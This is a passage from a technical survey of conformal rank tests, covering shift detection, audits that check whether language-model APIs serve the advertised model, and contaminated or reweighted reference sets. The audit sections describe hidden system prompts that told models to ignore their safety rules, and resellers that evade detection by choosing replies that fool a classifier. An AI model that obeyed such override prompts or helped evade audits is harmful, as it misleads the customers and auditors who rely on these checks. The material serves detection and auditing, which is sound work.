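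*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simpler bet, which multiplies by 1 + η(p − 0.5). The method learns the stake η, which can be positive or negative, from earlier p-values. In the paper's simulations with no change in the data, the bet's false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit even with large reference sets, and by more with small ones.

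For a given reference set of n frames, the average p-value of normal frames differs from 0.5 by roughly 1/√(12n). With the best stake, this error makes the natural logarithm of such a bet grow by about 1/(2n) per frame on average. To grow from 1 to 20, the bet needs a logarithmic gain of about 3, which takes about 6n frames. With 2,040 reference frames, that is about 12,000 frames, or ten minutes at 20 frames a second. Learning the stake takes extra time, but the growth never stops. The error is therefore a problem for detectors that keep one bet running, while a window of 20 frames is too short for it to matter.

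*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which uses 500 fixed reference scores to monitor filters for harmful text, calls its false-alarm guarantee nominal for this reason. It measured false-alarm rates of at most 1%, but on streams it drew from the same 500 scores. Those streams follow the reference distribution exactly, so the experiment could not have revealed the error.

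Shaer and colleagues correct the bet by subtracting a penalty:

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|e.

Here e is the margin that the DKWM correction adds to each p-value. The bet can now grow steadily only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than e, which is 0.039 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference set, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α.

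### Adding each new frame to the reference set

The online version of the test avoids the problem by adding each example to the reference set after testing it. The tenth new frame is ranked against the n original examples and the nine new frames before it. If all the examples are exchangeable, the order of the earlier scores doesn't help predict where the next one will rank. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the resulting p-values are independent. If the p-values are randomised, they are also exactly uniform, so the bet is fair and the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

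The drawback is that after a change, the unusual frames enter the reference set and make later unusual frames look normal. Shaer and colleagues simulated 100 reference scores and 300 normal ones, followed by 2,000 scores shifted up by one standard deviation. The first shifted scores have an average p-value of about 0.24. After 400 shifted scores, half the reference set is shifted and the average is about 0.37. By the end it is about 0.46, close to the 0.5 of normal data. If the bet doesn't reach its threshold early, it may never reach it.

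### Fair odds for a fixed reference set

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference set fixed and change the odds instead. They take the odds from the clustering rule for payments that share a reference set. If N_j of the first t − 1 new scores fell in the jth interval, the next normal score falls there with probability

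(1 + N_j)/(n + t).

Suppose there are 19 reference scores and three of the first ten new scores exceeded them all. The probability that the next normal score also exceeds all 19 is 4/30, or 13%, rather than 5%. A bet that pays out according to these probabilities is fair on average over reference sets, so Ville's inequality applies without a penalty.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of severe damage, using the uncertainty of a classifier's output as the score. The table shows how many damaged images each method needed before it had detected the change in 80% of trials:

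| Reference images | Exact odds | Online version | Penalised bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The penalised bet does badly here because its margin is wide for small reference sets (0.27 for 20 images at δ = 0.1). In exchange, its guarantee holds for the reference set in hand, while the exact odds give only a marginal guarantee, averaged over reference sets. Shaer and colleagues found that their method beat the online version once it had about 500 reference images.

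Kuang and Xia also prove that monitoring for longer cannot make up for a small reference set. With 20 reference scores from a normal distribution and a shift of half a standard deviation, no method that is valid for every distribution can detect the change with probability above 72%, however long it runs. An endless stream would determine the new distribution exactly, but it adds no information about the old one, which is known only from the 20 reference scores.

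Late changes are harder to detect because the bet has had time to shrink. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that the penalised bet's median detection delay rose roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal examples. They divide the initial stake among many bets that start at different times, so a bet that starts just after the change has lost none of its stake. For changes after 4,000 to 8,000 normal examples, this method was two to five times as fast as earlier ones.

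### Ranking whole drives

All these methods assume that the frames are independent or exchangeable when nothing has changed, but a car's camera frames are neither. One way to avoid this assumption is to rank whole drives. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) sets the alarm threshold by ranking a bet among bets computed from reference data, and assumes only that these bets are exchangeable.

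For the braking system, the score of an episode could be the highest value that M reaches during it. With the 108 normal episodes as the reference set, a test at the 5% level would raise an alarm when M exceeds the fifth-highest of their 108 maxima. The false-alarm rate would be 5/109, or 4.6% per episode, however strongly the frames within an episode depend on each other. The bet wouldn't have to be fair, because M would be used only as a score. But n would be the number of drives rather than frames, so a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 drives would require at least 999 normal drives of similar length.

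### A test on racing cars

Detectors that work in a simulator can fail on real vehicles. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026) tried to predict loss of grip from the data of 19 racing drivers, using a conformal method with a rolling reference set instead of a martingale. The method flagged 8,673 samples, an average of 15.3% per driver, but matched essentially none of the 14 recorded incidents. A fixed threshold at the 95th percentile flagged 23.4% of samples, although it should flag about 5% if the data are exchangeable. It matched one incident, about seven seconds in advance, but with so many flags this could easily happen by chance.

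## Language-model services: checking that outputs come from the stated model

Customers who pay for a language model over the internet usually receive only its text. The provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. A quantized model writes much like the original, so a single response is unlikely to look odd, but the ranks of a hundred responses can reveal a difference too small to see in one.

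### Reading a histogram of ranks

The customer needs a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the service gives one response and the copy gives n. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, the n + 1 responses are exchangeable, so the histogram of rank p-values over many prompts should be flat, as it nearly was for PixelDefend's clean images. The customer can check for flatness with a goodness-of-fit test, which tests whether data fit a stated distribution.

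When the histogram is not flat, its shape shows what kind of difference there is. Suppose the copy's scores follow a standard normal distribution and n is large. The table shows how the p-values divide among five equal ranges:

| Service's scores | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Flat |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 37% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 9% | Sloping |
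| Standard deviation 1.5 | 29% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 29% | U-shaped |
| Standard deviation 0.6 | 8% | 26% | 33% | 26% | 8% | Humped |

A slope down to the right means the service's responses are more unusual than the copy's. A slope the other way means they are more typical, for instance because the service chooses likely words more often. A U shape means the service's scores vary more than the copy's, and a hump means they vary less. In both cases the average p-value is still 0.5, so a test of the average would miss the difference.

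Weather forecasters used these histograms first. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and later rank the observed temperature among the forecasts. If the observation falls outside the set too often, the histogram is U-shaped and the forecasts are too much alike. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, credit Anderson (1996) and Hamill (2001) with this way of reading the shapes and apply it to software for Bayesian statistics. Such software uses data to update a prior distribution for an unknown quantity to a posterior distribution. To check the software, they draw a value from the prior, simulate data from that value, run the software on the data and rank the original value among n draws from the computed posterior. If the software is correct, the rank is uniform.

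An earlier version of this check, by Cook, Gelman and Rubin in 2006, divided the rank by n, treated the result as continuous, and converted it to a z-score, which is infinite when the rank is 0 or n. When Talts and colleagues tried it on a regression that their software fits accurately, the histogram wrongly suggested serious errors. Some of the distortion came from correlation between successive draws. Talts and colleagues instead keep the ranks as whole numbers, and recommend 999 or 1,023 draws rather than 1,000 so that the n + 1 possible ranks divide evenly into histogram bars. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the method to check whether the software works for the particular data an analyst has observed.

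Ties are a problem with text outputs because a model often gives the same short answer twice. Saad, Freer and colleagues (2019), in *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions*, give every output its own random number and compare these numbers when outputs tie. They warn against breaking each tie with a separate coin toss. If all 101 responses to a prompt are identical, 100 coin tosses put the service's response between the 40th and 60th places about 96% of the time, so the histogram of ranks has a hump in the middle even for a service that runs the stated model.

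Saad and colleagues also prove that if the ordering distinguishes every possible output, the ranks are uniform for all n only when the two distributions are identical. For a particular n, the ranks can be uniform even when the distributions differ. In one of their examples, one reference draw per observation could not detect a change that was symmetric about zero, because each observation ranked above its reference draw half the time. Three draws did about as well as standard tests, and 30 did better. The ordering also affects power, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) makes the same point about the quantity an analyst chooses to rank.

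### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply a rank-based goodness-of-fit test to language-model services. They send each of 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to the service once. A trusted local copy of the stated model answers each prompt 100 times.

Their score uses the local copy's predictions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Each token in the response gets a rank among all the tokens in the local copy's vocabulary at that step, with 1 for the most probable. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. For a response whose four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 20, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 3.00)/4, or about 1.02. Higher scores mean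 more surprising responses. Zhu and colleagues compared this log-rank score with four others, including the likelihood, and found that it best separated the original models from altered ones.

The test ranks each response only against responses to the same prompt. This removes differences between prompts, just as ranking boxes by size removed differences between small and large objects. The 100 ranks are also independent because each prompt has its own reference set.

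For one prompt, let a be the number of reference scores larger than the service's score, t the number equal to it, and U a random number between 0 and 1. Written so that small values mean surprising responses, the rank is

r = (a + Ut)/n.

The exactly uniform version, the randomised p-value derived at the start, is

(a + U(1 + t))/(n + 1).

Without ties, the first formula does not depend on U and gives one of 101 equally likely values (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), so its results are only nearly uniform. For example, a response with a = 3 gets 0.03 from the first formula and a random number between 3/101 and 4/101 from the second. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the second formula in its own version of the test.

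The last step compares the ranks with a uniform distribution by the Cramér–von Mises test. Let m be the number of prompts, and sort the ranks so that r₁ is the smallest. The statistic is

ω² = 1/(12m) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2m) − rᵢ)², summed over i = 1, …, m.

The fractions (2i − 1)/(2m) are evenly spaced, so ω² is small when the ranks are also evenly spaced. It increases when the distribution of ranks is sloped, U-shaped or humped. When the ranks come from an exactly uniform distribution, ω² averages 1/6 and exceeds about 0.46 in 5% of tests.

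Dividing by n raises the average slightly. Without ties, it becomes

(n + 2)/(6(n + 1)) + m/(6n(n + 1)),

which is 0.170 instead of 0.167 for n = m = 100. This raises the false-alarm rate at the 5% level to only about 5.2%. But the second term grows with the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts and still 100 references for each, the average would be 0.333, twice what it should be, and an honest service would fail far too often.

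### Model Equality Testing

Zhu and colleagues compare their test with an earlier one by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. This is a two-sample test, which collects several responses per prompt from both the service and a trusted source and asks whether the two sets look alike. It measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The statistic is

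(average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

This quantity, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, averages zero when both sets come from the same model. To find out how large it gets by chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" among the responses and recompute it. The auditor can also draw both sets from the trusted source many times, which requires more responses but may give the test more power.

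The choice of similarity measure matters because long responses rarely match exactly, so a test that counts only identical responses may find no matches in a small sample. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the position-by-position measure had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written). It had much less power against 16-bit weights, which are very close to the full-precision originals.

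Unlike the Rank-based Uniformity Test, this method needs only text from the trusted source. An auditor can therefore use the developer's official service as the reference for a model whose weights are secret. However, the method repeats each prompt, so a dishonest provider might notice the repetition and send those requests to the real model.

### The same model on different hardware

Zhu and colleagues checked for false alarms by running three models on one type of graphics processor, an A100, and comparing them with copies on another, an A6000. At the 5% level, these were the shares of 500 trials in which each test rejected the model:

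| Model | Rank-based Uniformity Test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.0% | 8.4% |

If the trials were independent, chance would typically move a 5% rate by about one percentage point. The rank test's results for Mistral and Gemma are within that range or close to it, but its 9.4% for Llama is too high to put down to chance. Differences in how processors round numbers could have raised the rate, because they can change the next token and everything after it. Dividing by n could also have raised it, because it makes the ranks slightly uneven. Both effects were present in every run, so the experiment cannot separate them. However, the calculation above suggests that the division accounts for very little, and Model Equality Testing, which doesn't use the rank formula, rejected even more often.

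### What the test detects

A dishonest provider may send only some requests to an altered model. Zhu and colleagues varied this share from none to all and averaged the detection rate over the whole range. An average near 0.05 means that the test did no better than its false-alarm rate. Each test used 100 requests to the service:

| Change | Rank-based Uniformity Test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
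| Llama, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden system prompts (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit quantization with so few requests. This may matter little to a customer if the responses are just as good, but passing either test does not show that a service uses full precision. The hidden system prompts, which were added to each request without the user's knowledge, told the model to ignore its safety rules. Both tests detected them easily, and the rank test did better in all six cases.

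The prompts also affect power. For Gemma with 4-bit weights, the rank test's average power was 0.392 on WildChat conversations, 0.297 on mathematics problems and 0.136 on programming tasks.

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through those examples. It also had the highest average power when they took five models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and replaced one with another.

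A third test in these comparisons pooled the log-rank scores from all prompts and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test. It rejected the same model on different hardware in at most 0.4% of trials, far below the nominal 5%. The test rejected too rarely because both samples used the same prompts, which made them more alike than independent samples would be. Its average for Gemma with 4-bit weights was only 0.017.

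Partial substitution is hard to detect because most ranks remain uniform. Halving the share of altered responses halves the rank distribution's distance from uniform, so the squared distance falls to a quarter. Zhu and colleagues show that, for small differences, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to this squared distance. Detecting substitution in 5% of requests therefore takes about four times as many prompts as detecting it in 10%.

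### Live services and a missing space

The same team then tested commercial services. These are the shares of trials in which each test rejected the service:

| Model | Service | Rank-based Uniformity Test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

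The tests disagreed sharply only about Mistral on Hugging Face. The service left out the space at the start of each response. That moved every later character one place to the left, so a comparison by position found hardly any matches. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rejection rate of Model Equality Testing fell from 100% to 21.1%. The original result was strictly correct, because the text did differ, but a customer could not have used it to tell which model was running.

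Zhu and colleagues count a service as different when more than half the trials reject it. Mistral on Hugging Face and Gemma on Nebius pass by this rule, but their rejection rates are still well above 5%, so small differences are likely. These could have a harmless cause, such as a different processor. Even the high rates for Llama show only that the service's output differs from the local copy's, not why.

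Gao and colleagues ran a larger audit in summer 2024. It covered 31 endpoints (each a particular model offered by a particular company) from nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's Llama. Because 16-bit weights are common and generally accepted, the team failed an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision and the 16-bit model. They repeated each test on ten samples and required at least half of the repeats to reject.

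Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together AI had no failures. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) Perplexity's responses to one prompt were unusually repetitive. Three samples gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the reference model's answers varied. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model, was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

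### Audits in 2026

Later audits covered resellers of closed models, whose weights are not public. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that 187 research papers had used, and tested eight models on each of three services. They first used a fingerprinting program, LLMmap, which guesses the model from its answers to a few chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. One advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

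Model Equality Testing, with the official services as the reference, rejected 19 of 22 combinations of model and prompt set for one reseller, 14 for another and 7 for the third. In a controlled check with known models, it wrongly rejected 4.67% of cases where the model was as stated and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

The results for Gemini-2.5-flash show that passing depends heavily on the prompts. All three resellers passed Model Equality Testing on competition mathematics problems, and the fingerprints also matched, but the same test rejected all three when the prompts were harmful requests. The model answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and only about 37% through the resellers.

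In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise models from features of their answers, such as the number of reasoning steps. It identified 97% of responses from the official GPT-5 as GPT-5. Nine of the ten resellers they studied offered GPT-5, and for three of those, it identified less than 50% of responses as GPT-5. This is strong evidence that these resellers' responses differ from the official model's, but the classifier lacks the finite-sample guarantee of a rank test.

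In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) compare a service's current output with its earlier output, so they don't need a trusted copy of the model. This can reveal that the model has changed, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

### Honest services do not all behave alike

The null hypothesis of these tests covers the settings as well as the model. These settings include temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Providers may also discourage repeated words or add a default system prompt. Mei and colleagues point out that an honest provider can therefore fail a test against a single reference configuration.

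Suppose a rank test uses 200 prompts, and a provider replaces 10% of the responses with ones that score above all their references. A rough calculation shows that the average of ω² rises by about 0.67, enough to exceed the usual cutoff of 0.46 in most tests. But if an honest provider's settings raise every score by only a quarter of a standard deviation, the same calculation gives a rise of about 1.15. A cutoff high enough to allow for those settings would miss the substitution.

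Mei and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They recalibrated the Rank-based Uniformity Test and Model Equality Testing to tolerate 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, both tests had zero power against the main substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The team adapted these competing methods itself, but the calculation suggests that the loss of power is hard to avoid.

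Their alternative, API-TAIL, uses the fact that settings affect all responses while partial substitution affects only some. The method first uses the local copy to score how surprising each response is, in standard deviations, relative to text the copy would generate itself. It then chooses a single temperature that brings the average score as close as possible to zero, which removes most of the effect of the settings. Finally, it counts the responses that still score above 3. To set the cutoff for this count, the method simulates honest audits under each legitimate configuration, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each, and takes the largest.

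On 26 endpoints that served the stated model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of responses replaced, the method detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the advertised model. With long responses at default settings, it detected that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the provider replaced a quarter of the responses.

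An audit can falsely flag an honest provider whose settings the auditor did not think to include in the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from their list, they falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short responses.

### Substitution in the middle of a conversation

A reseller can also start a conversation with the advertised model and switch to a cheaper one later. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that the cheaper model then imitates the style of the earlier replies. A classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek served as Claude Sonnet fell from 97% to 72% after such a switch. Even without a switch, a model's style changes during a long conversation. When the reference responses came from new conversations, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected all nine genuine models in at least 55% of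 repetitions.

Tian's method, LINEUP, collects the official model's replies to the same conversation and ranks the reseller's reply among them. The ranking uses a score from a classifier that estimates how likely the advertised model is to have written the text. LINEUP computes the p-value with the exactly uniform formula, which uses n + 1, and needs no local copy of the model.

The experiments used only four official replies per turn. At α = 0.05, the test therefore rejects only if a + U(1 + t) is at most 5 × 0.05, or 0.25. This requires the reseller's reply to score above all four references and U to be at most 0.25. So a single turn can never detect more than a quarter of substitutions, however different the models are.

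LINEUP therefore uses Fisher's test to combine the p-values from four turns. Each turn has new references, so an honest reseller's p-values are independent, unlike those of payments that share a reference set, for which the test fails. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the advertised models, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and raised false alarms in 5.6% of 160 honest conversations. The 16 official replies needed to audit Sonnet cost about $0.45.

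The official replies must also be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the reseller's replies, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations with Sonnet.

### Providers that know about the test

The Rank-based Uniformity Test uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once, so a provider cannot easily tell an audit from normal use. But Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows how the test works. They suggest such a provider could send a prompt to the real model whenever a cheaper substitute was likely to produce an unusual log-rank score. The test also needs the real model's weights, so it cannot be used to check closed models.

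Tian tested an informed opponent, using open models in place of the closed ones. The simulated reseller generated eight replies with the cheap model and returned the one that LINEUP's classifier rated most like the advertised model, which reduced detection from 90% to 78%. When the auditor instead scored replies by their likelihood under the advertised model, detection was still 95%. Tian therefore advises auditors to keep their score secret. The reseller also has to pay for eight replies to deliver one, which offsets some of its savings from substituting the model.

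## Contaminated and outdated reference sets

Some of the false alarms in the language-model audits came from official replies that were only a few days old. Reference sets can go out of date in many other settings too, which often makes the test raise false alarms. They can also contain unnoticed out-of-distribution examples, which usually make the test miss anomalies.

### Hidden outliers usually cost detections

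Suppose five of a bank's 99 reference payments are unnoticed frauds that score higher than any normal payment. Every new normal payment has at least five reference scores above it, so its p-value is at least 6/100. At α = 0.05 the bank never flags a normal payment, but it also misses a new fraud that scores above all 94 normal reference payments and below the five old frauds, because that fraud's p-value is 0.06. Without the five frauds in the reference set, its p-value would be 1/95, or about 0.01.

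Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this. Let n₀ be the number of in-distribution reference examples and n₁ the number of outliers, with n = n₀ + n₁. If we pool a new in-distribution input with the reference set, the test flags it only if it has one of the top ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ scores. Any of the n₀ + 1 in-distribution examples is equally likely to be the new one, so each outlier in a top place lowers the false-alarm rate by 1/(n₀ + 1). If β is the expected share of the outliers that score above the threshold, the false-alarm rate is at most

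α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (β − α).

The test is therefore conservative whenever β is larger than α. Any detector that flags these outliers more often than it flags normal inputs meets this condition.

The condition can fail if the outliers get low scores, as house numbers did with a likelihood-based score. If the five frauds scored below every normal payment, the false-alarm rate would be 5/95, or 5.3%. This is the maximum with five outliers, so light contamination cannot raise the rate much if the score function was fixed beforehand. An attacker who can add records to the reference set would do more damage by adding high-scoring ones, because five are enough to disable the bank's test at the 5% level.

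nonconform's *Understanding Conformal Inference*, a software guide, warns that contaminated reference data invalidate the guarantee. That is true in general, but lost power is usually the bigger problem.

### Labelling the most suspicious examples

A bank that deletes its highest-scoring reference payments to remove contamination may also delete normal ones. If it deleted the top five from a clean set of 99, a test at the 5% level would flag any payment that scored above the fourth-highest remaining score. That score was originally the ninth-highest, so the false-alarm rate would be 9%.

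Bashari and colleagues instead have an expert label the m highest-scoring reference examples, then remove only the true outliers. In the bank's case, labelling five payments is enough to find all five frauds.

This procedure needs its own proof because the labelling depends on the reference scores. The proof compares it with a hypothetical procedure that pools the new input with the reference set and labels the top m + 1 examples. This labelling would not remove an in-distribution input, so the hypothetical procedure treats all in-distribution examples alike. It also flags at least as many inputs as the real procedure if m is at most α(n + 1). The real procedure's false-alarm rate is then at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1), and lower if high-scoring outliers remain in the reference set.

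Bashari and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. Three were tables of shuttle readings, card payments and network connections, with 2,500 reference examples each. In the other six, CIFAR-10 images were in-distribution and the outliers came from six other image collections, with 3,000 reference images. The training data had the same contamination rate as the reference set. These are the averages over 100 random splits for outliers from a collection of texture photographs, with α = 0.01 and 50 labels:

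| Outliers in reference set | False alarms, untreated | False alarms, top scores deleted | False alarms, 50 labelled | Power, untreated | Power, 50 labelled | Power, clean reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| 3% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 16% | 23% | 23% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 12% | 21% | 22% |

The untreated false-alarm rates agree with the theorem. With 5% contamination, the reference set contains 150 outliers and 2,850 normal images, and the test flags 12.3% of outliers. The bound is 0.01 − (150/2,851) × (0.123 − 0.01), or 0.41%.

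Labelling 50 images exceeds the theorem's limit in this table, since α(n + 1) is only 30, but the false-alarm rate stayed within 1%. At α = 0.02, where 50 labels are within the limit, the gain was smaller. With 5% contamination, labelling raised power by 38% on average over the six image datasets. A fully clean reference set would have raised it by 67%, but 50 labels cannot remove all 150 outliers.

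The same 50 labels are less useful for building a clean reference set from randomly chosen examples, because a test at the 1% level needs at least 99 reference images.

### When normal inputs change

Suppose a hospital has 90 X-rays of adults and 10 of children in its reference set, in the same proportions as its patients. Its detector learned mostly from images of adults and gives every child's image a higher score than any adult's. At α = 0.05, it flags an image if at most four reference images score at least as high. It therefore flags 5 in 11 normal images of children and no normal images of adults, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 4.5%.

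Then a nearby children's clinic closes, and half the hospital's patients are now children. The false-alarm rate rises to 23%, although the detector is the same and every image is normal.

When the scores of in-distribution inputs drift upward, the false-alarm rate rises by a larger factor at stricter significance levels. For example, if these scores follow a normal distribution and all shift up by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6% at the 5% level, and from 1% to 3.4% at the 1% level.

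In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky describe an extreme case. To find a new particle, they look for an excess of unusual collisions near one mass and take their reference collisions from neighbouring masses. On a public dataset, their classifier's score depended on mass even for ordinary collisions. This dependence alone produced an apparent excess of about 46 standard deviations, far above the five at which physicists usually announce a discovery.

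A model may still be right about an input that triggers an alarm. The hospital's diagnostic model may read children's X-rays as accurately as adults', just as the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled most noisy images correctly. To find out, the hospital has to compare the model's diagnoses with confirmed ones for a sample of children. Conversely, if a new disease produces the same shadows on the lung as an old one, the model's diagnoses may become wrong while the images still look in-distribution, and no test that uses only the images can detect the errors.

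### Weighted rank p-values

If the hospital knows how its patients have changed, it can correct the p-value. Let f(x) be the density of normal inputs when it collected the reference set, and g(x) their density now. The ratio w(x) = g(x)/f(x) shows how much more common inputs like x have become. The weighted rank p-value is

p = (w_new + Σ w_i over reference examples that score at least as high)/(w_new + Σ w_i over all reference examples).

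If all the weights are equal, this is (b + 1)/(n + 1). Otherwise, the new input's weight replaces the +1.

We can justify the formula by pooling the n + 1 examples and working out the chance that each is the new one. If example i is the new one, the likelihood of the pooled data is g(x_i) times the product of f(x_j) over the others, which equals w(x_i) times the product of f over all n + 1 examples. That last product is the same for every i, so the chance that example i is the new one is its share of the total weight, instead of 1/(n + 1). The p-value adds up these shares from the highest-scoring example down to the new one, so the examples that would get p ≤ α have a combined chance of at most α.

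At the hospital, children have gone from 10% to 50% of patients and adults from 90% to 50%. The weights are 5 for children and 0.56 for adults. Only their ratio matters, so we can use 9 and 1. Suppose a new child's X-ray scores below two of the reference children and above everyone else:

- The ordinary p-value is (2 + 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.03, and the hospital flags the image.
- The weighted p-value is (18 + 9)/(180 + 9), or 0.14, and the hospital does not flag it.

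At the 5% level, the weighted test flags only children who score above all ten reference children. It flags 1 normal child in 11, which lowers the overall false-alarm rate from 23% to 4.5%. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, multiplying normal scores by 1.25 raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%, and weighting reduced it to about 4.5%.

The correction assumes that normal images of children look the same as before and that only their number has changed. The reference set must also include some of these images, because without them no choice of weights could show what a normal child's X-ray looks like.

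### Estimated weights

The hospital usually has to estimate the ratio. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from current ones. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of being current, that input's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

The guarantee is only approximate when the weights are estimated. If the hospital weighted children three times as much as adults when the correct ratio was nine, its false-alarm rate would be 9.1%. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel. When Araz and Spannowsky multiplied each true weight by random noise, typically changing it by a factor of up to about 1.6, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the nominal level.

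A further problem is that the current inputs may include anomalies. If the classifier learns that a certain kind of fraud is typical of current payments, it gives those frauds a large weight. Since w_new is in the numerator of the p-value, a large weight raises their p-values, and the test can miss them.

Estimating the weights partly from the reference set can also help. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that in large samples, this can give a less variable result than using the true ratio. Suppose the hospital's reference set happened to contain 14 children and 86 adults. Children are half the patients, but the true 9-to-1 ratio would give them 59% of the total weight. A ratio calculated from the actual counts would give them exactly half.

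### When a few examples carry most of the weight

Weighting reduces the amount of usable data even when the ratio is correct. A standard measure of how much remains is the effective sample size, (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i². For the hospital it is 180²/900 = 36, so the 100 reference images are about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones.

The smallest possible p-value also rises. For a child it is 9/189, or 0.048, compared with 1/101 without weights, so a test at the 1% level can never flag a child's X-ray, even one of a knee. Randomisation removes this limit but makes the result depend on chance. The knee X-ray's p-value is then uniform between 0 and 0.048, so it falls below 0.01 only 21% of the time.

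Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measured how much power weighting loses on nine datasets, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. On WDBC, a set of breast-cancer measurements with 178 training examples, weighting lowered power from 28% to zero. With randomised p-values, power fell from 44% to 9%. On a satellite dataset with more than 2,000 training examples, power fell only from 25.9% to 24.9%.

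One proposal is to replace the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the weighted scores, which can give p-values as small as needed. On the WDBC dataset, this kept power at 35% when weights were used. But the smoothed p-values have no finite-sample guarantee, because they depend on the shape of the curve beyond the highest reference score.

The experiment shows the drawbacks of weighting but not its benefits, because Hennhöfer and Preisach split each dataset at random, which left no change in the normal data for weighting to correct.

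### The nonconform software

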